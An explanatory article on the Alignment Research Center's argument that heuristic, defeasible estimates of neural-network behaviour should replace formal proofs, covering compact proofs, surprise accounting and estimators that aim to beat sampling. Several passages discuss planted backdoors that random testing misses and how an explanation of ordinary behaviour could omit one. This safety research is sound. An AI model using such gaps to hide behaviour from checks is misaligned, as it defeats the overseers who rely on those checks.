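# ARC's case for heuristic explanations over formal proofs about neural networks

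## Why ARC thinks proofs about large neural networks will not work

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit organisation that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 to work on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In June 2024, ARC researcher Jacob Hilton set out the organisation's view that provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. He proposes instead "heuristic explanations", which are best estimates that stay open to revision.

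People want guarantees about neural networks because testing can miss failures. If a million randomly drawn tests produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail thousands of times daily, and that estimate assumes the requests resemble the tests. Random tests would also almost never reveal a backdoor, a behaviour someone has planted to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. ARC hopes to use knowledge of a network's inner workings to check, before deployment, that it will not behave dangerously in situations nobody foresaw.

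A neural network is a long calculation that takes in a list of numbers representing, for instance, a piece of text. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by tables of adjustable numbers called weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. These intermediate results are called activations. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs score well on examples, so the developers have the complete formula but cannot tell from it what the network will do. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, adds a step called attention, in which the calculation at one position in the text draws on other positions in proportion to computed scores.

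Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property on every input the statement covers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its outputs from its weights and activations. In principle, interpretability should help with verification, since someone who knows how a network reaches its answers can skip most of the cases a proof would otherwise have to check. ARC describes its research as an attempt to combine the two.

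### The Compact Proofs study

ARC funded an experiment on this combination. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers, with a single attention layer and little else, to output the largest of k numbers. In the main experiments on these max-of-k models, k was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. The team trained 151 models for k = 4 from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 0.9992, and another 604 for other values of k.

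They inspected the weights and found that the model uses a simple method. The attention step gives each number roughly 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is smaller by one, so the largest number dominates, and another set of weights copies that number to the output. ARC uses the word "structure" for patterns like these, which make a computation behave differently than it would by chance.

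The researchers then wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which yields a provable lower bound on the model's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its bound.

| Proof | Method | Operations (rounded) | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | Checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
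| Sub-cubic | Bounds parts of the model separately, then combines the worst cases | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Quadratic variant | Cuts the cost further in two of the model's three paths | 2²¹ | 0.283 |

The cubic proof uses a theorem that a one-layer attention model is right on a given input if it is right on all the three-number sequences related to that input. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof reduces the computation by a further factor of 16 and lowers the proven accuracy by another 25 points. Some cruder variants with the same amount of computation proved an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent.

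Better understanding did lead to better proofs. When the simplified picture of attention matched a particular model more closely, the bound for that model was tighter at the same proof length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), an outside account of interpretability methods, therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. It describes a program that takes a model and an explanation of it and returns a worst-case bound. An inaccurate explanation makes the bound looser, and a complicated one makes the proof longer.

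Gross and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difficulty to compounding errors. The attention scores in their models come from multiplying four tables of weights. A proof that uses little compute keeps the simple patterns in each table and treats the rest as an error term, the part of the computation that the explanation leaves out. In the model they examined most closely, the error term shifts the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. This is harmless because the scores of consecutive numbers differ by about 7, as calculated from the paper's figures. But a proof that avoids multiplying out the four tables cannot use the figure 1.85. It has to bound the error from the sizes of the separate tables, assuming that each one stretches its input in exactly the direction that the next one stretches most. The crudest such bound was 2,732, about six times the whole range of scores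 from 0 to 63.

### From error terms to a general argument

Hilton thinks this small case illustrates a general difficulty with proofs, which must account for every way in which parts of a network could interact, including interactions incidental to the behaviour in question. He gives the example of an image-recognition network in which an early curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one. The weights between them seem enough to explain the later neuron. A proof, however, would also have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal. Researchers reasonably assume that there is none if nobody has pointed one out, but a proof cannot rely on that assumption.

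Every interaction that the explanation leaves out becomes an error term, and the proof must assume that each error takes its worst possible value. Suppose that a network's correct answer leads the runner-up by 5 units, and that 10,000 small leftover effects each push the lead up or down by 0.01. If all of them push down, they remove 100 units, so a proof that uses only their sizes cannot show that the correct answer stays ahead. If their signs behave like coin flips, the total is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 unit, and the chance that they erase the lead is less than one in a million.

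Depth makes the gap wider. A follow-up to the Compact Proofs study, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), bounds the error layer by layer with a rule of the form

ε(l) ≤ K(l) · ε(l−1) + δ(l),

where ε(l) is the error bound after layer l, K(l) is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a difference, and δ(l) is the fresh error the layer adds. With K = 2 and a fresh error of 0.01 at every layer, the bound after 20 layers is about 10,500. If the layers in fact neither magnify nor shrink the errors, the total cannot exceed 0.2.

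The worst case here is over the unexplained parts of the network, not over inputs. The max-of-k proofs bound average accuracy over all inputs, but they still have to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation omits. ARC's own estimate for the same model approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and is much closer to the true accuracy.

To escape the pessimism, a prover would have to show that the leftover effects do not line up, which means proving a lack of structure. ARC thinks this is usually infeasible and cites well-known cases outside AI, such as the normality of π, the claim that every string of digits appears in π as often as it would in a random sequence. Samora's *The Afterlife of Pi* (2026) recounts how the mathematician Augustus De Morgan ran into this difficulty in the nineteenth century. Among the 607 digits that William Shanks had calculated by hand,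 7 appeared only 44 times, while an even share would be about 61. In about one in five random sequences of that length, some digit strays that far from its even share. The count therefore gives little reason to suspect a pattern, but it is also far from a proof that there is none.

The Collatz conjecture is another of Hilton's examples. Take a whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. If odd and even steps came up like coin flips, the number would shrink on average by a factor of 3/4 from one odd value to the next, so it should eventually come down. A proof has to rule out even one starting number whose steps happen to keep it from coming down. Hilton also mentions certain cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that their output looks random, and the spread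 of a gas across a room in a formal physical model.

### Unfound proofs and long proofs

Since Hilton wrote in 2024, AI systems, alone or with mathematicians, have solved dozens of open problems within a few months, so "out of reach" has become a less stable description. His two mathematical examples, the Collatz conjecture and the normality of π, still seem to be unproven. ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics done by AI agents, lists the full Collatz conjecture as open, but carries a partial result from September 2026 that a fixed positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. On 1 December theHigherGeometer (2026), writing on a social network for mathematicians, suggested Collatz as perhaps the hardest open conjecture that is simple to explain. No proof that π is normal appears to have been announced either, though results now arrive so quickly that the absence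 of an announcement is weaker evidence than it would have been two years ago.

Another result from that autumn counts more directly against Hilton's premise. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, as djbinder reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about lack of structure. Each whole number is given the value 0 if a prime divides it more than once, and otherwise +1 or −1 according to whether it has an even or odd number of prime factors. The hypothesis is true exactly if the running total of these values up to x grows more slowly than x raised to any power above one half, as a total of coin flips does. Mathematicians therefore now have a proof that a famous sequence lacks a certain kind of structure, which counts against taking ARC's examples to mean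 that such proofs are beyond human or machine ability.

ARC's case against proofs about neural networks need not depend on anyone's ability to find them. A network with finitely many possible inputs always has a proof of its exact accuracy, which consists of running every input and recording the answers. But with 50,000 possible tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so this proof would be far too long to write down. ARC's case requires that, for large networks, no proof is both short enough to write down and tight enough to be useful. A better mathematician, human or artificial, can find a short proof that everyone else has missed, but only if one exists.

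There is some support for this stronger claim, all of it indirect. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases no short, humanly intelligible description exists of why random errors fail to build up from layer to layer. Complexity theory also offers some support. For networks built from the common ReLU function, deciding whether any input breaks a simple stated property is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest of the problems whose solutions are quick to check. A bad input, once found, is a short proof that the property fails. When no bad input exists, however, most theorists expect that no proof system can always give a short proof of that. These results concern the worst case over all possible networks, and trained networks may be easier to prove things about. Hilton's remark that natural generalisations of Collatz are undecidable has the same limitation. It means that no algorithm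 can settle every problem in the wider family, but Collatz itself may still have a proof of a few pages.

The Compact Proofs study does not settle the question either, because it compares 102 strategies and proves nothing about strategies that nobody tried. Measuring the four tables in a less wasteful way lowered the bound of 2,732 to about 43. A trick that compares entries within a row gave 7.94, and removing the leading patterns from each table first gave 5.67, all without multiplying the tables out. The actual error was 1.85, so most of the original looseness was a defect of the first method. The tighter bounds did require more computation, and a method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights gave a bound of 97.

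### Larger networks

A one-layer model that picks the largest of four numbers is weak evidence about systems with dozens of layers. Hilton can fairly say that if errors already spoil the proofs that need less computation in such a simple model, they will have more room to compound in models with more layers. A defender of proofs can answer that the cubic proof scales better than one might expect. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the sequence length, so for 50,000 tokens and 100 positions it would take about 10¹⁸ operations, well within the reach of present computers. But the theorem that makes this saving possible covers only models with one attention layer and nothing else. The study's models had no MLP layers, which alternate with attention in ordinary language models, and its authors list models with MLP layers as future work.

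*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a compact proof, so that researchers don't have to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. A crosscoder is a companion network trained to rewrite the activations of all layers as one list of features, each ideally with a recognisable meaning. On small language models, the recipe yields informative bounds for single MLP layers, but for a whole model the error terms are still so large that the bound is uninformative. The researchers expected this, since a crosscoder identifies features without explaining how the network computes one from another. They think that other ways of splitting up the computation could reduce the error.

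Ladner and Althoff (2026), who come from the separate tradition of automatic network verifiers, also study companion networks that restate a model's activations as readable features. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, they examine how far the companion can depart from the model when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. For GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, they proved upper limits on the mismatch at every layer. But the verifiers cannot yet carry a set of possible inputs through the whole model, so at each layer they drew the region to be verified around activations from sampled inputs. No one has yet proved that this region contains every activation the altered sentences could produce. When they tried to enclose all the possibilities, the enclosures often became too loose to be useful, much as Hilton's argument would predict.

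However, the proved limits grow in later layers, and so do the mismatches that Ladner and Althoff found by searching for bad inputs. Some of the worst case's apparent pessimism is therefore accurate. Training selects the weights and an attacker selects the inputs, so errors that would cancel if their signs were random can add up in practice. Anyone who sets the worst case aside has to explain why this will not matter.

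### Training networks to be easier to verify

If short, tight proofs do not exist for the networks that companies now train, developers could try to train networks that have them. This reply to ARC does not depend on progress in mathematics, because developers would be changing the networks instead of improving the methods of proof.

So far the evidence for it comes mainly from the companion networks. In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the researchers penalised a crosscoder during training whenever several features acted on the same neuron at once, because these overlaps produce one of the error terms in the proof. The strongest feature's average share of the activity at a neuron rose from 30 to 80 per cent, but reconstruction error also rose by 20 per cent. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the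 full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10 per cent without a penalty. The trade-off looked much the same across models that differed a thousandfold in size, which is mildly encouraging about scale. However, the bound for a complete model was still too loose to be informative.

Ladner and Althoff went further and included the verifier's own calculation in the training of a companion network for GPT-2. At the layer they report on, the proved limit on the mismatch fell by about 90 per cent. But of the twenty features most active on the original sentence, only two or three provably stayed active under synonym changes. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changes for 21 per cent of paraphrases that replace a single word. The verified regions were also still too small, by a factor of five at that same layer, to chain the guarantees for separate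 layers into one for the whole model.

In both papers, the model under study stayed fixed while its companion improved. Ladner and Althoff propose retraining blocks of the language model too, but leave that to future work. They also leave open whether a model can become that much easier to verify without losing some of its abilities.

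## Heuristic explanations and how ARC scores them

ARC would rather change what counts as an acceptable argument than train networks to be easier to verify. It defines a heuristic explanation as a best guess about a quantity, such as a network's accuracy, based on whatever structure someone has pointed out and the default assumption that there is no more. The guess is defeasible, meaning it can be revised when someone points out further structure.

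The digits of π are the simplest case. We know of no pattern in them, so we can treat them as random and estimate without a proof that a tenth are 0.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, name the rule behind guesses of this kind. If we have estimates for two quantities X and Y but know nothing about how they are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

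E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

If we have no reason to expect two events to be correlated, we estimate the probability that both happen by multiplying their probabilities, since nothing justifies a higher or lower guess. Mathematicians have long reasoned this way informally, and the paper's aim is to make the practice precise.

Interpretability researchers already rely on the same default when they assume that nothing cancels the signal between Hilton's two curve detectors. If someone found an "anti-early curve detector", researchers would add it to the calculation and lower their prediction of how strongly the later neuron responds.

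### How new structure changes an estimate

A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. To estimate how many pairs of neighbours x and x + 1 are both prime, we presume that the two events are independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives about N/ln²N pairs, or roughly 5,200 below a million. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. Once we notice that one of any two neighbours is even, the estimate falls to a single pair, 2 and 3, because 2 is the only even prime.

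That probability of 1 was worthless, even though every step followed the rule. Christiano and colleagues explain that such probabilities cover only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that someone will find more structure. This matters for safety because a heuristic estimate that a network fails once in a billion uses doesn't come with an estimate of the chance that someone has missed something.

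Revisions can also take real mathematical work. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence gives a probability of 1 that a solution in positive whole numbers exists. But mathematicians found that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small solutions, so the estimate drops to 0. In another case, the heuristic did better than Euler. He conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power, whereas the heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

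ARC hopes to reach robust conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, which can work only if people can usually find the reason when an estimate is wrong. The evidence from number theory is somewhat encouraging. In 1853 Chebyshev observed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1, and mathematicians found a heuristic explanation, though it took them decades. Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because no formal definition yet separates good heuristic arguments from bad ones. Mathematicians have also had centuries to study the primes, much longer than anyone will have to study a newly trained network before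 its release.

### Comparison with proof, sampling and interpretability

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and it establishes nothing about the statement unless the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues want a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a numerical estimate. It needs a set because one argument can undermine another, whereas a single valid proof is conclusive. If one of the arguments proves that the quantity lies between two limits, the estimate should also lie between them.

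Sampling also gives an estimate without a proof. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, it very probably outputs 1 on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues concede that this is more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because there is no key consideration to overlook. But the test would give the same result for a circuit with the same behavior and a scrambled structure, so it doesn't explain why the circuit behaves as it does. Sampling is also impractical for very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples, while an argument from the circuit's structure can sometimes do it quickly.

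A heuristic explanation is a formal object from which a program computes a number, and nobody has to understand the whole of it. ARC expects such explanations of large models to be about as large as the models. An ordinary interpretability account, by contrast, describes in words what parts of a network do, so it works only where people can understand those parts.

### An estimate for the max-of-k model

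*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) tried the approach on a small transformer like those in the Compact Proofs study. The model picks the largest of 10 different numbers between 1 and 64, so there are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs. Wu estimated the model's "soft accuracy", the average probability it assigns to the right answer.

The estimator takes each possible largest number in turn. It first calculates how the attention scores are distributed, both for the largest number and for the others. This step is exact except for the rounding that comes from storing each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of the values. Attention then converts the scores into shares that add up to one, so each share depends on all ten scores. At this step, Wu presumes that the scores of the other positions are independent random draws. He presumes independence again when he adds up the contributions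 to each of the 64 output scores. He then calculates the probability of the right answer from these scores and averages it over all the possible largest numbers.

The estimate took about three seconds and came to 0.99992, against a measured value of 0.99990. The two values are close partly because the model is almost always right. The estimated probability going to wrong answers is 0.00008, about a fifth below the measured 0.00010.

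In a harder test, Wu added random noise to every parameter to make 100 damaged versions of the model with a wide range of accuracies. The estimates for these versions were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten averages per distribution consistently lowered the estimates, so coarse rounding may account for part of the excess. Wu is unlikely to have tuned the estimator to fit, because he had few settings to adjust and did not use the results to choose between methods.

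By comparison, the cubic proof for the k = 4 model gave a lower bound almost five percentage points below the true accuracy. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, but it fits ARC's claim that approximating the error terms is better than bounding them. However, a proved lower bound can never overstate a model's accuracy, while Wu's estimator usually did, and overstating accuracy is the more dangerous mistake in a safety check.

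### Surprise accounting

If explanations need not be proofs, people could invent one for any result they liked. ARC therefore scores them by "surprise accounting":

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly calling a fair coin flip carries one. The surprise of the explanation measures how often it "just worked out" for no apparent reason, or equivalently how many free choices its author had. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation. These correspond respectively to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but because both are in bits, we can add them, and a lower total is better.

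Hilton's worked example is a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which take the same 8 inputs. Each half is a tree of 7 AND and OR gates with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

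| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise given the explanation (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of all gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so each adds one bit, for a total of 256 bits. A brute-force proof would also have to check 256 cases.

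Noticing that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, and 256 of them carry 106.25 bits.

The NOT gates follow a pattern too. In the 8 pairs of wires that come from the inputs, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other half has none. In the 7 later pairs, including the pair that enters the final gate, the halves match. Noticing this for all 15 pairs takes 15 bits, in addition to the one bit for the OR gate.

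The pattern makes the signals entering the two halves opposites, with a correlation of −1. The explanation still treats the choice between AND and OR as random at every other gate. If two corresponding gates differ in type, their outputs remain opposites, but if they are the same type, the correlation is zero on average. The correlation therefore halves at each layer and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, and the negative correlation lowers the probability of this from 25 to about 21.9 per cent. The probability of TRUE is then 0.78125, which leaves a surprise of 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits.

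So 15 bits of explanation reduce surprise by just over 15 bits, a net gain of 0.08 bits. A search that selects steps by their immediate benefit could easily miss this pattern, even though the best explanation builds on it.

That explanation adds the observation that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This takes 7 bits for the 7 pairs, which brings the explanation to 23 bits. By De Morgan's laws, the rules for negating ANDs and ORs, the bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half. Any statement joined by OR to its negation is TRUE, so no surprise is left. Only this explanation amounts to a proof, because the others still leave each input a substantial chance of producing FALSE.

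ARC judges whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the score with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the halves with an OR gate. The copying fixed 7 gates and whether a NOT gate appeared in each of 14 places. The join fixed the type of the final gate and the match between its two input wires. That makes 23 yes-or-no choices, the same as the score, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation unless some further pattern arose by accident.

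The best explanation need not be a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, we would expect no explanation to do better than treating its output as random. For a network that has memorised a list of facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total score.

For a trained network, the amount of optimisation is much harder to determine. Wu uses the number of parameters as a rough budget, about 8,500 for his max-of-k model. He has not added up the surprise of his own estimate, but strongly suspects that it exceeds the budget. His estimator may therefore be a poor explanation by ARC's standard, even though it predicts fairly accurately.

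In the longer term, ARC plans to automate the search for explanations. A program would start from a general explanation with many adjustable parameters and tune them to minimise total surprise, as training tunes a network's weights. ARC expects to have to do this while the network is training, partly so the explanation can account for any backdoors.

### Objections to the score

The score depends on which alternative circuits are considered. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit because Hilton considers only AND and OR. If there were four equally likely types of gate, it would take two bits, and the full explanation would take 31. The gap between 31 and more than 100 would still be decisive, but a difference of 0.08 bits could easily disappear. Hilton concedes that the choice of this "reference class" is somewhat arbitrary and that the problem is unresolved. He would like to allow explanations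 that combine several reference classes, or even use subjective ones. The choice could matter much more for a neural network, which has no obvious list of alternatives, than for a toy circuit.

Readers also noticed a resemblance to minimum description length, an established method that picks the model giving the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Hilton agrees that the basic idea is the same but says the task is different. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, minimum description length would pick a trivial circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, whereas the task in surprise accounting is to explain why a particular complicated circuit always outputs TRUE. The distinction is fair, though minimum description length is similarly arbitrary, since the length of a description depends on the language used.

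A more practical objection is that Hilton already knew that his circuit always outputs TRUE. A developer who wants to show that a model never does something dangerous does not know whether it ever does, so it is unclear what the explanation should explain. Hilton suggests starting from a fact that sampling can establish, such as that the model misbehaves less than once in a million runs. The developer would look for the explanation of that fact with the lowest total surprise, then use it to calculate how likely misbehaviour is. In the circuit example, someone who knew only that the output is TRUE on at least 99 per cent of inputs would probably still find the 23-bit explanation, and would then learn that there are no exceptions. Hilton also suggests explaining the model's general performance first, then adjusting the explanation to focus on rare events.

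This works for the circuit because the common and rare cases have the same cause. A backdoor has a separate cause and hardly affects the behaviour that sampling can measure, so an explanation of ordinary behaviour could have a low score and still omit the backdoor. This may be why ARC wants to build explanations during training.

People can also mislead an estimator by choosing which arguments to show it. If a quantity is the sum of many positive and negative terms, someone could correctly calculate all the positive terms and leave out the negative ones. The estimator could then return a figure that is far too high, and surprise accounting would not prevent this. Surprise accounting would still help people who search for arguments in good faith, because it favours short arguments over long calculations of individual terms.

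### The attempt to formalise heuristic estimators

Mathematicians can check a proof against fixed rules, but no such rules exist yet for heuristic arguments. Christiano and colleagues listed properties a good estimator should have, such as linearity (the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates) and respect for proofs. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all of these properties, and they believed that any fully precise estimator then available would also accept spurious arguments.

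Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, proposed a further requirement: an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no further information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth decimal of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and that of √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits, the estimate reaches the true value, 78. At the start, though, the estimator should have no reason to expect the estimate to rise or fall, because the estimate should already reflect any such reason.

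Writing G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ for a smaller set contained in Π, they express this as

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

This equation resembles the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. However, a programmer could satisfy it by adding a special rule for expressions of this form, without making the estimator any more sensible. The equation also applies the estimator to its own output, so it helps little in deciding how the estimator should handle simple inputs.

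They therefore tried an alternative called accuracy, which replaces the outer G with an ordinary average over a collection D of similar problems:

average over D of (Y − G(Y | Π)) · X = 0.

Here X is a simpler predictor of Y. The condition means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not improve it. When X is always 1, this means the errors average to zero.

They rejected accuracy after trying it on two problems. The first was to estimate the average product of n correlated, normally distributed variables with mean zero. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways of pairing the variables, which has 3 terms for 4 variables and more than 650 million for 20. Partial sums are natural predictors, and linear regression would combine two of them accurately. But finding the right weights is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting problems that researchers believe have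 no efficient solution. The paper conjectures that no efficient way of combining them is accurate. An approximate method exists, but it can be extremely slow when the partial sums are nearly identical.

The other problem concerned the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, one takes every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplies the chosen entries together and adds up the products. The row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole table each give a simple estimate. The regression that combines these estimates accurately can give a negative answer even when no entry is negative, although the permanent of such a table can't be negative. The team found a more natural combination, the row estimate times the column estimate divided by the whole-table estimate. It never goes negative on such tables, and they can justify it by presuming independence,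 but it fails the test of accuracy.

They thought the greatest weakness was perhaps that someone has to choose the collection D, and the choice seems arbitrary. Surprise accounting has much the same problem with its reference class. An estimate about a particular network should depend on what we know about that network, and it is unclear which other networks belong in the average.

The paper leaves open how to formalise unpredictable errors. Linearity and respect for proofs have held up as requirements, but an estimator can meet both and still change its answer in response to arguments that contain no useful information. By the time the paper appeared, ARC had mostly switched to building statistical models of a network's activations and using them to answer questions about its behaviour.

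## Whether heuristic estimates work on neural networks

Surprise accounting lets ARC compare explanations of the same behaviour, but it doesn't specify how accurate an estimate has to be. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the standard that an estimate of a network's average behaviour should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. Experiments, and sometimes proofs, can show whether a method meets this standard.

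ARC also began to call its estimates "mechanistic" instead of "heuristic". A mechanistic estimate follows deductively from the network's weights and does not assume that sampled runs are representative. Suppose an estimator's only explanation of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because the tests show only the outputs for those 100 inputs. It would raise its estimate to 1 only if given a structural reason to do so. ARC illustrates "mechanistic" with cases like this but has no formal definition of it.

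### Why ARC wants to beat sampling

ARC imagines developers training a model against a catastrophe detector, an AI system that labels each output as catastrophic or not. The developers would search for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe and train the model to make catastrophes rare even on those inputs. Both steps require estimating the probability of catastrophe, and doing this by sampling is extremely slow when the probability is small.

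In ARC's example, the detector fires only if three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and someone who understands the model can see that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only because the conditions are independent. If a single hidden trigger caused all three, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher, and measuring each condition separately would not reveal the mistake.

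### The matching sampling principle

ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network architecture has an estimator G, and that every setting of the weights has an explanation of at most about the same length as the weights. Given that explanation, G should satisfy three conditions for every error tolerance ε:

- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
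- Its error satisfies E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
- G is mechanistic.

Here M(c, x) is the network's output, x is the random part of the input, and c is a context, also chosen at random. The average of 1/ε² samples has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so the right-hand side is what sampling achieves. With ε = 0.01, G is allowed about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network and a typical error of one per cent of the output's standard deviation. Without the context, there would be only one average to estimate, and the explanation could simply contain it. A short explanation cannot list the averages for a huge number of contexts.

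An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. In this version, a second algorithm builds the explanation during training and takes at most a constant factor longer than the training. If the two took equally long, the developer's costs would double.

ARC believes the principle mostly for intuitive reasons. Suppose a simple heuristic estimates a circuit's average output as 0.5, and the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference would take about 10,000 samples. ARC argues that a gap too large for chance must come from some structure, which we can describe in an explanation. For example, the output might depend on only 10 of the 100 input bits. The estimator can then run all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average with less work than sampling.

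### First attempts at rare outputs

ARC worked on rare events before it formulated the principle. In 2024 Gabriel Wu, who built the max-of-k estimator, and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate how often a small language model produces a particular rare token. Some methods extrapolated from a statistical model of the activations, much as a heuristic explanation would. Others searched for inputs that produce the token, then corrected for the bias the search introduced. Both kinds beat plain sampling, but the search methods did better.

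### Cumulant propagation in random networks

By late 2025 ARC had matched sampling on a simpler problem, estimating how often a random point lies on the chosen side of every plane in a set of random planes. In May 2026 it published a result for whole networks, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks without attention. The non-linear function in each layer is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average of each output over such inputs for one particular set of weights.

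Their method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of the activations' distribution through the network without running it on any input. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The presumption of independence is a special case. For any two quantities,

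E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + κ(X, Y),

where κ(X, Y) is their covariance, and presuming independence means setting it to zero. Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K and ignores nearly all the higher ones. With K = 2, it works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, whose means are 0, variances 1 and covariances 0.
2. Multiply by the weights W. The means μ become Wμ and the covariance table Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step adds no error.
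3. Apply ReLU. Treat each neuron's value as normally distributed and calculate the new mean and variance. For each pair of neurons, multiply the covariance by both neurons' probabilities of being positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then multiply by the last table of weights and read off the means.

For instance, a first-layer neuron has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 2 before ReLU, and a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68 after it. If two such neurons had a covariance of 0.1 before ReLU, their covariance after it would be about 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025.

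Step 3 is approximate, but the terms it neglects shrink as the network's width n (the number of neurons in a layer) grows, because the covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n. A neuron's own variance does not shrink, so the method has to handle variances separately. When the team removed this separate handling and a related correction, the error no longer fell with width.

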